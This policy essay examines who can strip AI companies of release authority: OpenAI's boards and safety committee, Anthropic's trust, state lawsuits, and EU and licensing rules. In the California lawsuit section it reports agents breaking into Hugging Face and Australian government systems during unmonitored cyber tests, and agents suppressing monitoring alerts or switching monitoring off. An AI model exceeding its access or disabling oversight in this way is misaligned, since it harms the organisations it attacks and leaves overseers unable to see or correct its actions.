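Altman denied this in testimony. He said "I was not trying to deceive the board" and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

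Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told people that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That seems right, because the directors would no longer know which of the chief executive's other assurances to believe. But Schizer was assuming that the lawyers' claim was true, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour.

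After deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted this advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* pointed out that the case ended before jurors could consider its merits. Musk had asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give the nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to Ruwitch (2026). His lead lawyer responded to the verdict with the word "Appeal", according to IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*.

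The verdict therefore doesn't vindicate Altman or the directors who dismissed him. The directors testified under oath, but they were defending a decision that had gone badly for them, and Altman was defending his reputation.

### Why the removal failed

The board may have failed because its grounds were weak, because it explained them badly, or because no board could have held out against almost the whole staff.

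Weak grounds for removing Altman were probably not the main problem, because the people who knew most about those grounds don't seem to have come to doubt them. Sutskever testified that he supported reinstatement to keep the company from being destroyed, and didn't say that he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty. According to Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, Murati also testified that Altman had misled people. If that's a fair summary of her evidence, two senior people who considered Altman dishonest signed the letter to bring him back.

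The grounds had a practical weakness, which was that they were hard to explain to 700 people in a morning. A pattern of many small incidents may be a good reason to stop trusting someone, but a single accusation, such as that he had hidden a failed safety test, would have been much easier to explain.

The board explained its decision poorly. The employees got a vague statement about candour, while Altman and Brockman were reportedly phoning them to say there had been an "evil coup". The employees' letter accused the directors of incompetence and rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety. The board's stated reason was Altman's lack of candour, so the employees were partly responding to a reason they had inferred or heard elsewhere. The directors may have kept quiet to protect the people who had complained to them or to avoid being sued, but they could have prepared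 a few examples that avoided both problems.

Microsoft's offer meant that employees had little to lose by leaving. It also meant that an employee who agreed with the board might still sign the letter, because she didn't want to be one of the few left at a nearly empty company. An example with invented thresholds shows how much can depend on the first few hours. Suppose 200 of the 700 employees will sign no matter what the board tells them. Another 200 will sign once 150 colleagues have, 270 more will sign once 350 have, and 30 never will. The first 200 signatures are enough to bring in the second 200, and those 400 are enough to bring in the next 270, so the letter ends up with 670 names.

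If a better explanation had persuaded 60 of the first 200 to wait until 150 colleagues had signed, the letter would have stopped at 140 names. If it had persuaded only 40, all 670 people would still have signed.

Nobody knows the real thresholds, so a better statement may or may not have saved the board. But the threat of mass resignation explains the outcome better than weak grounds do, since it swayed even Sutskever, who had written the case against Altman. The poor explanation probably led more staff to threaten to resign. OpenAI's structure kept investors from voting on the chief executive, but it couldn't stop one of them from offering the staff jobs. OpenAI's directors backed down to people who had no vote, unlike the East India Company's directors, who had backed down over Hastings because the shareholders who elected them objected.

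A smaller withdrawal of authority might have lasted. The board could have kept Altman as chief executive but required its own approval for every major release, and it's hard to imagine 670 people resigning over that. But the directors thought he was misleading them, so they would have needed someone else to give them information about each model.

### The people who could remove Altman now

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation now appoints the company's directors through special Class N stock and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It could therefore replace the board with directors who would dismiss the chief executive.

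Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people voting on whether to remove the company's directors would be deciding about themselves or their colleagues. If everyone votes, a majority is six, so at least four of the votes for removal would have to come from those nine.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to keep its mission and commercial success moving together. The defence has some merit, because two separate boards could give executives contradictory orders, and a nonprofit director who never attended the company's meetings might know very little about the company. But the people who judge whether the company's directors have failed should not be mostly those same directors.

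Altman is himself a director, and the only one who belongs to management, according to Not For Private Gain. At the trial, Molo described him as chief executive of both the nonprofit and the company and asked whether he could fire himself. "I have no present intent of doing so," Altman eventually replied. (By September, Not For Private Gain was reporting that the nonprofit had yet to appoint a chief executive.)

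Altman gave a good argument for removable leaders earlier in his testimony. In 2017, Musk wanted control of a proposed for-profit subsidiary, and the other founders asked what would happen to that control when he died. Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children, according to Altman's account in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman told the court he didn't think one person should control artificial general intelligence.

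The board's newest business recruits have their own ties to the company. In July 2026, David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY, joined both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI was considering a stock market listing in 2027. Both banks are prominent OpenAI customers, and OpenAI profiles them on its website. A director whose company depends on a model has a reason to want the next version released on time, though buying software from OpenAI doesn't make a director disloyal, and a banker may be better than a researcher at spotting a misleading report.

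A listing could also change the nonprofit's power. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval before it creates new stock that can vote for directors or amends its charter to the nonprofit's disadvantage. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that, after a listing, the nonprofit will keep its Class N rights and the Safety and Security Committee its contractual rights. The approval rule is useful only if the nonprofit's directors are willing to refuse, and nine of them also sit on the company's board.

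### The committee in practice

The Safety and Security Committee started out much weaker than it is now. OpenAI (2024) announced it that May as a group of four directors, including Altman, to make recommendations to the full board. Altman left the committee later that year. In November 2025 it still had four members, and its chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

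In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He wouldn't say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he had to answer under oath, and said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had delayed other models by asking for more information before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

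OpenAI wanted to ship a model, the committee asked it to wait, and it waited. This is the best evidence that anyone inside the company can stop a release. Unlike the dismissal in 2023, the committee's decision doesn't seem to have caused a crisis.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models these were, how long the delays lasted, or what the committee wanted fixed. A two-day delay to finish some paperwork and a two-month delay over a bioweapons risk would both fit Kolter's testimony. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much. The public learned of the delays only because Musk sued. The committee could publish the number and length of its delays each year without revealing any technical secrets.

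The committee's members are also part-time. Five people each giving it one day a week would equal one full-time employee, overseeing a company that runs millions of model tests. They need staff, but the nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and its known hires work on grants and general operations, according to Not For Private Gain.

Daily Journal reported that when Molo asked why the nonprofit had gone so long without full-time employees, Altman answered that its wealth was in shares it couldn't easily sell. That may explain the lack of grants, but not a lack of oversight staff since the restructuring, because the company must now supply the nonprofit with people and resources at no cost. Even if the company does so, staff on loan from it would have to wonder what would happen to their careers when they went back.

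Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the division of work differently at the trial. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He had been asked whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, so he may only have meant that it doesn't do research. If he meant that it doesn't need to check the company's work, he was describing a much weaker nonprofit than the one California and Delaware negotiated for.

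The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. It seems to have met that deadline on September 9, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. The announcement doesn't mention the deadline. Christiano also joined the committee, and he can attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

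Christiano strengthens the committee, which previously had only one member outside the company's board. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he doesn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But he is also another committee member with another job. He advises the US government on AI, though he recuses himself from anything about OpenAI in that role.

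Christiano thinks outsiders should judge AI companies by behaviour and results they can verify. By that standard, the committee's two delays are some evidence, because Kolter confirmed them under oath, but they would be stronger evidence if outsiders knew what had changed before the models came out.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. On paper, the trust is more independent than OpenAI's nonprofit board because Anthropic's chief executive isn't a trustee.

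Anthropic chose the first trustees. Under the terms that the Harvard forum published in 2023, trustees serve one year at a time and elect their own successors. In October 2026 Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, filled one of two vacancies, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, a summary of a Fortune article. He joined Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, who had joined in July.

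The four trustees are distinguished and have no obvious need for Anthropic's approval. But most have other jobs, and none is known mainly for AI research, so they would need expert help to tell whether a Risk Report was wrong. A trust with vacancies is also easier to dominate, as Hastings's council in Bengal was after it shrank to two.

The trust would find it hard to remove the chief executive, because only the directors can dismiss him. If all seven directors vote and the three from the founders' side support him, the trust's four directors must all vote against him, so he would stay if one of them had doubts and didn't. The trust could then replace that director and try again, but by the second vote Anthropic's staff would know what was happening and could start getting job offers, as OpenAI's did.

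Under the 2023 terms, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power, but the published account gave no percentages. Anthropic described this power to make changes as a safeguard in case the trust's experimental design went wrong.

The rule's effect after Anthropic's listing depends on whether it survived and whose votes count. Suppose it survived, the threshold is 75%, and the 50.1% of the vote that the founders control on general matters also counts here. Other stockholders couldn't change the trust without the founders. The founders would need another 24.9%, or about half of everyone else's votes. They might well get those votes if the trust had just tried to dismiss a popular chief executive and the share price had fallen by a third.

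There still has to be a way to change the trust, because otherwise nobody could do anything about trustees who became lazy or eccentric. But the people who can change it have money in the company, and they are most likely to do so when the trust has just cost them money. One remedy would be to make changes take effect only after a delay, such as a year. Stockholders could then still fix a badly designed trust, but their vote would take effect too late to protect a particular executive or release.

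### When management removes the safety team

Executives also withdraw authority from the people below them, usually much more easily. In 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, under Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. The company dissolved the team less than a year later, in May 2024, after both leaders resigned.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company told her in late 2024 that it was dissolving her team too. She remembered the end of the Superalignment team as part of the same news. OpenAI let team members look for other jobs inside the company, but Campbell didn't find one where she could continue the work she cared about, and left. She thought it would be hard for OpenAI to achieve its mission without that work.

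Neither team could block a release, so OpenAI didn't strictly take deployment authority away from them. But it did remove some of the people who might have warned those who had that authority. More recently, the company has disputed reports that it disbanded its Preparedness team, and its dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is also disputed.

A company can have good reasons for reorganising safety work. Researchers in a separate team may write reports nobody reads, and may do more good working alongside the engineers who build the models. Outsiders can tell whether a reorganisation has weakened safety work by asking who now does each of the old team's tasks, how much computing power and time they have, and whether they can still take a warning to someone above their manager. If nobody can name the person who took over a task, the company has probably dropped it.

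The dismissal of Altman and the dissolution of these teams show how unequal the two kinds of withdrawal are. Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman, but the removal lasted five days. A safety team's resignation frightens executives much less, because the company can release products without the team. A researcher who resigns because a model isn't safe may even make that model easier to release.

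A rule that protects safety thresholds should therefore also protect the people who apply them. The rule could require the Safety and Security Committee to approve any decision to dissolve a safety team, cut its budget by more than a fifth, or dismiss its leader. Executives could still reorganise, but they would first have to tell the committee who would do the safety work. The committee should also interview people who leave, since they are often the only employees with nothing left to lose by answering. These interviews would work only if the people leaving hadn't signed agreements that stop them from talking.

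### Signs that an internal power is usable

Charters and contracts show what a board or committee may do. Whether it could actually do it is partly a matter of guesswork, but some signs are visible from outside:

| Sign | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has used the power, and the result lasted | Two formal requests delayed releases; the dismissal of Altman lasted five days | There seems to be no public record of the trust removing a director |
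| Executives don't sit on the body that oversees them | Altman sits on the nonprofit's board but has left its safety committee | The chief executive isn't a trustee |
| The overseers have their own staff | No public evidence of dedicated oversight staff | Little public information |
| They can take a small step before a drastic one | The committee can delay a single release | The trust can refuse to approve some Risk Reports and request outside reviews |
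| The people they overrule can't easily change the rules | The nonprofit must approve changes to its own rights, but most of its directors also run the company | Stockholders could change the trust by a supermajority under the 2023 terms |

Being able to take small steps, such as delaying a release, probably matters more than it seems to. If a committee delays two or three releases a year, employees get used to it and executives start allowing time for it. A body that can only dismiss people will rarely do so, and everyone will treat it as an emergency when it does. On this point OpenAI's committee is better placed than Anthropic's trust, even though the trust is more independent.

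It is harder for outsiders to judge whether a board is prepared, but the board can check for itself. Before voting to remove a chief executive, the directors should be able to produce a statement with two or three specific examples that their lawyer has cleared for publication. They should also know which senior managers will support them in public and what the largest investor is likely to offer the staff. OpenAI's directors told one manager about the removal in advance, and three days later her name was first on the letter asking them to resign.

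## Withdrawing authority from outside the company

OpenAI's directors gave way in 2023 because most of the staff threatened to leave. A judge wouldn't have to give way to such a threat, since her job doesn't depend on whether an AI company keeps its researchers. But courts and regulators can stop a product or order a change in conduct much more easily than they can take authority away from the people in charge.

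A court order to take a dangerous model offline stops a product, and an order not to test hacking models without monitoring changes a company's conduct, but the same executives still make the next decision. Removing their authority would require replacing the directors, dissolving the corporation, or revoking a licence that the company needed for its releases.

A court order that regulates a company's conduct can come close to withdrawing authority. If a court required the company to get approval from a court-appointed monitor before releasing its most dangerous models, its executives would keep their jobs but lose part of their power.

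The main legal routes sort like this:

| Route | Who can use it | Main power | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit for unfair competition or public nuisance | State attorneys general and some private groups | Changes conduct, and may stop a product | Unlawful, unfair or deceptive practices, or harm to a considerable number of people |
| California's memorandum with OpenAI | California's attorney general | Changes conduct | A broken promise or inaccurate information |
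| Charity law | Attorneys general | Can remove a nonprofit's directors | A serious breach of their duties |
| Section 284 of Delaware's corporation law | Delaware's attorney general | Ends the corporation | Abuse, misuse or nonuse of its powers |
| California's SB 53 | California's attorney general | Changes conduct, through fines | Missing safety documents, false statements, unreported incidents or a broken safety framework |
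| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | European Commission | Changes conduct or stops a product | A breach of the Act or a serious concern about systemic risk |
| EU AI Act, for bodies that certify AI systems | National authorities, then the Commission | Removes the body's authority | The body no longer meets its requirements or neglects its duties |
| Licensed private overseers (a proposal) | The government body that licenses them | Removes the overseer's authority | Whatever the licensing law lists |
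| White House accord of September 2026 | Nobody | None, because it is voluntary | None |

### Enforcing the California memorandum

California Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed in a memorandum not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, but he never approved it. His agreement depended on OpenAI's documents and statements being accurate and leaving out no important facts.

Suppose old emails showed that OpenAI had told Bonta its safety committee reviewed every major release, when the committee had skipped three. He could argue that he was free to object after all. But the transaction closed in 2025, and investors have held stock in the new company since then. A judge would probably hesitate to undo it over three missed reviews.

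He would do better to ask a court to order OpenAI to keep a particular promise. Under the memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and both sides accepted its jurisdiction. If the company shut Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, out of a board meeting, a judge could order the company to admit him under the clause that lets him attend. The promise that directors will consider only the mission on safety questions is much harder to enforce, because the state would have to prove what they had considered.

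The memorandum doesn't set a penalty for breaking a promise, list any breach for which OpenAI's directors would lose their authority, or name anyone to replace them. Even the East India Company's first charter let the Crown revoke its privileges on two years' notice.

Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. This mainly protects the state, because it stops OpenAI from cancelling its promises when they become inconvenient. Nearly all the promises are OpenAI's, so Bonta would gain very little by cancelling them.

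The promises about control last only while the nonprofit holds its special Class N stock, which its board may decide to give up. Bonta gets 21 days' notice before a change of control, and the period doesn't start until he has all the important facts. He can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. If he thought the change was a mistake, he would have about that long to persuade a court. The same clause doesn't fund investigations of incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

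The memorandum does not affect either side's rights in other lawsuits, so Bonta can sue OpenAI on other grounds without first showing that the company broke the agreement.

### Removing a charity's directors, or ending the corporation

Charity law comes closest to providing a real power to withdraw authority. California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act gives the state's attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts. It also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, including OpenAI's.

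Courts can generally remove a charity's directors for a serious breach of duty if an attorney general asks. At OpenAI, removing the nonprofit's directors could change who runs the company, because they choose the company's board. The state wouldn't need a separate case against that board or the chief executive. But a California judge might be reluctant to remove the directors of a Delaware corporation, so the two states' attorneys general would probably have to work together.

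They would also need better evidence than a release that went wrong. In 2020 New York's attorney general sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a nonprofit that campaigns for gun rights, alleging that its leaders had spent its money on themselves. A judge ruled out dissolution in 2022, but the case against the leaders continued. In 2024 a jury found that Wayne LaPierre, who had run the association for decades, had misused millions of dollars. The judge barred LaPierre, who had already resigned, from holding a paid post there for ten years. The case took four years, and it concerned spending, which leaves records. It would be harder to prove that directors had not honestly weighed the risk of a cyberattack.

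Section 284 of Delaware's corporation law is more drastic. It lets the state's attorney general ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its powers. The court can then appoint trustees or receivers to wind up the business. Attorneys general seem to use this power very rarely. Delaware has good reason to be careful with it, because companies incorporate there partly for its predictable law.

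Revoking an AI company's charter might not make anyone safer. The receivers would have to dispose of the company's models, and the highest bidder might be a competitor with no safety committee. The court could attach conditions to the sale, but section 284 focuses on the rights of stockholders and creditors. Revocation is much better suited to a sham company with nothing worth selling than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

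### People v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, in the court that the memorandum names for disputes, but under laws that apply to any business. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance. It doesn't cite charity law or the memorandum. The defendants are the nonprofit, the company and up to 100 others whom the state may name later.

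The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while breaking its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately ran those tests without the safeguards it builds into its public models. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint also covers agents that got into other organisations' systems, including Australian government websites, where they accessed non-public data in June.

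A public nuisance is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state fears agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and banks.

A judge deciding whether to order an end to a nuisance will want to know whether it is continuing. OpenAI told the Associated Press that since the attack it had strengthened its safeguards, published detailed reports and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. Bonta's best reply is OpenAI's own report in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If agents can still do this, the danger isn't over, but if OpenAI has since fixed the problem,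 it can argue that it finds and repairs its own faults without a court order.

The state wants injunctions, the return of money OpenAI gained through unfair practices, and the surrender of any profits from them. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, roughly one for each time OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If it instead counted a misleading statement to a million customers as a million violations by each defendant, they would total $5 billion. Any penalty against the nonprofit would also come out of charitable money, which Bonta's office is supposed to protect.

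The injunctions probably matter more than the penalties, but their effect depends heavily on their wording. If a judge ordered OpenAI to test its models "safely", the two sides could argue for years about whether it had complied. Anyone with access to the logs could check compliance with an order never to run a cyber evaluation without the monitors that read models' reasoning. Such an order would have applied to the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack, where those monitors weren't running.

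None of these remedies alone would remove a director. An injunction could narrow the executives' authority by requiring an outsider to approve some tests, but the executives would still decide what to build and when to release it.

The deception claim could also discourage companies from making specific safety promises. A company can lose in court for promising constant oversight and not providing it, but it is much harder to accuse of deception if it promised nothing. If California wins on this claim alone, other companies' lawyers may tell them to publish vaguer safety policies. The nuisance claim doesn't have this problem, because it depends on the danger and not on what the company said about it.

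OpenAI has said it will keep engaging constructively with Bonta's office, although the state accuses it of thwarting the investigation. No court had ruled on either claim by November 17. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on November 22. The case still seems to be at the allegation stage.

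### Suits that would stop development

Other plaintiffs have asked courts for more. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. The suit mainly concerned self-harm and violence. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reported that in September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the judge to bar OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails.

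If the judge agreed, OpenAI could keep building models, but its executives would lose the power to do so on their own judgment. That would be a much larger withdrawal of authority than an order about one product. Someone would then have to decide who the third party was, what it could refuse and who paid it.

The motion was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. After Florida filed the motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. OpenAI may have paused for its own reasons, so the pause is weak evidence that the motion worked.

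Eight more states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT's users. They want a court to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values. No existing test would prove this to a judge, so the condition might amount to a ban. An order that named particular tests would be easier to obey and enforce, although passing them would prove less than the states are asking for.

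On November 12 a group of nonprofits sued in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing advanced models. They relied heavily on warnings from the companies' own executives. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* mentions Dario Amodei's 2025 suggestion that AI development had a 25% chance of leading to disastrous outcomes.

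A warning like that is fair evidence that a company knew about a danger. But if plaintiffs win mainly by quoting executives' warnings, executives will stop giving them, and the public will know less about the risk. The nonprofits may also have trouble showing standing to sue. And they want a single judge to decide whether a whole industry may continue, a question most people would expect a legislature to answer.

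### What governments can withdraw under AI laws

California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that doesn't publish the required safety documents, makes false statements about catastrophic risk, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own safety framework. Nobody can use the law to halt a release or remove an executive. A $1 million penalty won't make a company wait three weeks if the delay would lose it a $10 billion funding round.

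SB 53's main value may be that it gives outsiders something definite to check. A company subject to the law must publish a framework and follow it, so it can't avoid deception claims by publishing nothing. But the law mostly leaves the framework's content to the developer, so a company can still write an undemanding one.

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger powers over general-purpose models, which include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets it request three kinds of measure from the developer:

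- steps to comply with the Act
- steps to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it

A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which might well make it reconsider a release.

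The Commission can inspect a model before taking action, so it should know more than an attorney general who has to rely on subpoenas. But powers to withdraw and recall products are designed for models that are on the market. They may do little about a dangerous model that a company only tests or uses internally, as OpenAI was doing before the attack on Hugging Face.

The Act allows authority itself to be withdrawn from notified bodies, but not from AI companies. Notified bodies are organisations that European governments designate to check certain high-risk AI systems, such as some that identify people by their faces. Under Article 36, if a notified body no longer meets its requirements or fails in its duties, the national authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation, depending on how serious the failure is. If a government doesn't act, Article 37 lets the Commission impose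 these measures.

These rules are far more complete than California's memorandum. They state the grounds for withdrawal, allow milder steps before it, and let someone else act if the first authority won't. They also cover the certificates that the notified body has issued, some of which can stay valid for nine months if another body takes responsibility for them. European lawmakers could write such rules fairly easily because a notified body, unlike an AI company, gets its authority from the state.

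The White House accord of September 2026 gives no one the power to withdraw a company's authority over AI deployment. But if a company publicly claimed to be following the accord while ignoring it, a state could try to sue the company for deception, as California is doing over OpenAI's statements.

Stronger American rules would probably have to come from Congress. Barmann notes that it hasn't passed a comprehensive AI bill, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard—not 50 discordant state ones." If Congress adopted such a standard and overrode state law, states could lose some of their powers before ever using them.

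### Licensing the overseers

Congress or a state could also license private organisations to oversee AI companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A developer could choose a government-authorised private overseer, which would check whether the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect the developer from some lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

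Ball doubts that a central government regulator could adapt fast enough, and would let several overseers compete with different methods and prices. He would also have them oversee whole companies instead of individual models, partly because developers update their models almost every week. An overseer could then examine research practices and models used only inside the company, which the power to recall products may not cover.

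A company that lost its certification under this plan could still release models. It would lose only its legal protection, which may be worth less to it than a quick release. Suppose a developer without this protection would expect to pay $400 million a year in damages for misuse. It will accept the overseer's tests if the resulting delays cost it $250 million a year, but will leave the scheme if they cost $600 million. The threat of losing protection is therefore weakest when a company is most eager to release, unless courts start awarding much larger damages.

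Competition between overseers creates another difficulty, because a developer could leave a strict overseer for a lenient one. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this race to the bottom. An obvious safeguard is for the government to revoke a lenient overseer's licence, but the law would need to state when it could.

A 2025 version of California's SB 813, a bill for a similar system, let the attorney general revoke an overseer's designation if its plan was misleading, if it systematically failed to follow the plan, or if it lost its independence from the AI industry. The attorney general could also revoke the designation if the overseer's methods became obsolete or a model it had certified caused significant harm.

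Most of these grounds sensibly concern the overseer's conduct or competence. The ground about obsolete methods is especially useful for AI, because an honest overseer could keep using a test that every new model had learned to pass. Harm from a certified model is a worse reason to revoke an overseer's licence automatically, because that could make overseers as timid as a safety committee that loses its authority after any bad outcome.

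Revocation would also affect the overseer's clients. Suppose one overseer certifies four of the six largest AI companies, and the government finds that the overseer has been ignoring failed tests at one of them. If revoking its licence ends the legal protection of all four, three careful companies lose their protection because of problems at the fourth. The government might decide not to revoke the licence because of the disruption. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four firms could audit most of the largest companies, and regulators had to worry about what would happen if another collapsed.

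A licensing law could reduce this problem by letting certified companies keep their protection for a few months while they find a new overseer, unless they helped hide the failures. It could also limit each overseer's market share so that the government does not come to depend on any one of them.

This kind of revocation takes authority from the overseer, but the AI company still decides on its own releases. A legislature would have to make certification compulsory for those releases to depend on authority that the government could withdraw. Ball keeps certification voluntary so that his system has to compete with ordinary law, and he rejects absolute control over AI development as an aim. His approach is probably easier to enact than a compulsory licence, but a reckless company could choose not to take part.

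### The case against outside withdrawal

Bonta's complaint is good evidence that outsiders know less about an AI company than the people inside it. He accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and he admits that the full extent of the problem is unknown. The L.A. Times reported that his office has asked anyone with relevant information to contact it. A state still looking for basic facts is poorly placed to choose new directors or decide which tests a company should run.

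But a company shouldn't be able to keep its authority by withholding the evidence against it. Lawsuits also help outsiders find out more, since courts can order a company to hand over documents and make its officers testify. Elon Musk's suit revealed the safety committee's two delays this way. So a state that knows little about a company has good reason to begin with orders about information and conduct, and to ask for someone's removal only after it has seen the files.

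Delay is harder to fix. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July. Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November, about four months after the attack. That's quick for a state government, but OpenAI had restarted its largest training run in August. Bonta's earlier review of the restructuring took a year and a half, as he noted in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

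Courts can issue temporary orders while a case continues. Florida asked for one and was still waiting about two months later. A legislature could avoid some of this delay by making suspension automatic when an easily checked condition is met. For example, a developer that missed the deadline for reporting a serious incident could lose the right to release new models until it filed the report. But the rule wouldn't apply to a company that hadn't discovered its own incident, so it wouldn't have stopped the Hugging Face attack.

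OpenAI's main complaint is that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has. It made a similar point about Florida's suit, saying it wanted policies for the whole industry and "not just one company". This is a weak defence, because other companies' failures don't excuse OpenAI's, and it was OpenAI's agents, not a competitor's, that broke into Hugging Face. Bonta also said in September that he was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

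The complaint is stronger as a warning about a remedy's effects. Suppose a court stopped OpenAI from training new models for six months, and its customers and best researchers moved to a competitor with worse safeguards. The public might be in more danger, even though OpenAI had deserved the order. An order requiring OpenAI to monitor its tests would carry much less of this risk, because the company could comply and stay in business.

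The choice of target is more worrying when political motives can influence it. An attorney general who plans to run for higher office may prefer to sue the company that voters have heard of, and a government may go after one that has refused to do it a favour. Limits on the grounds for withdrawal and review by a judge make such targeting harder. A rule that applies to every company whose models reach the same level of danger also helps, because a government that wanted to punish one of them would have to explain why it had spared the others.

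## Deciding who takes over and when authority is returned

A government with good grounds for taking release decisions away from an AI company still has to find someone else to make them and decide what the company must do to get them back. The US government did this with Boeing when it took back a power the company had held on its behalf, used that power itself for years, and then returned it in stages.

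### How Boeing came to certify its own planes

Every new airliner that Boeing builds needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the plane is safe to operate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, can issue these certificates itself, but it also lets some manufacturers issue them on its behalf. Boeing does this through a unit that FAA (2026) describes as an independent group within the company that represents the agency, though its members are Boeing employees.

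This is delegation in the strict sense, under the terms of section 44702(d) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Issuance of certificates*. The head of the FAA can rescind a delegation at any time, for any reason he considers appropriate. He can also reconsider a single decision made under the delegation, on his own initiative or at the request of someone affected by it. If he finds the decision unreasonable or unwarranted, he must change or reverse it.

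The FAA needs hardly any reason to end Boeing's authority, but it has to find something wrong with one of Boeing's decisions before overriding it. The more drastic power is therefore easier to use. This is understandable because Boeing has no right to act for the government, whereas an airline may be relying on a certificate that Boeing has issued.

In December 2020, Congress narrowed what the FAA can delegate to manufacturers. If a design feature's failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, the FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind it, such as how quickly a pilot will react to an alarm, before letting the manufacturer decide that the feature meets the safety standards. Routine tasks are exempt.

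### What the FAA took back

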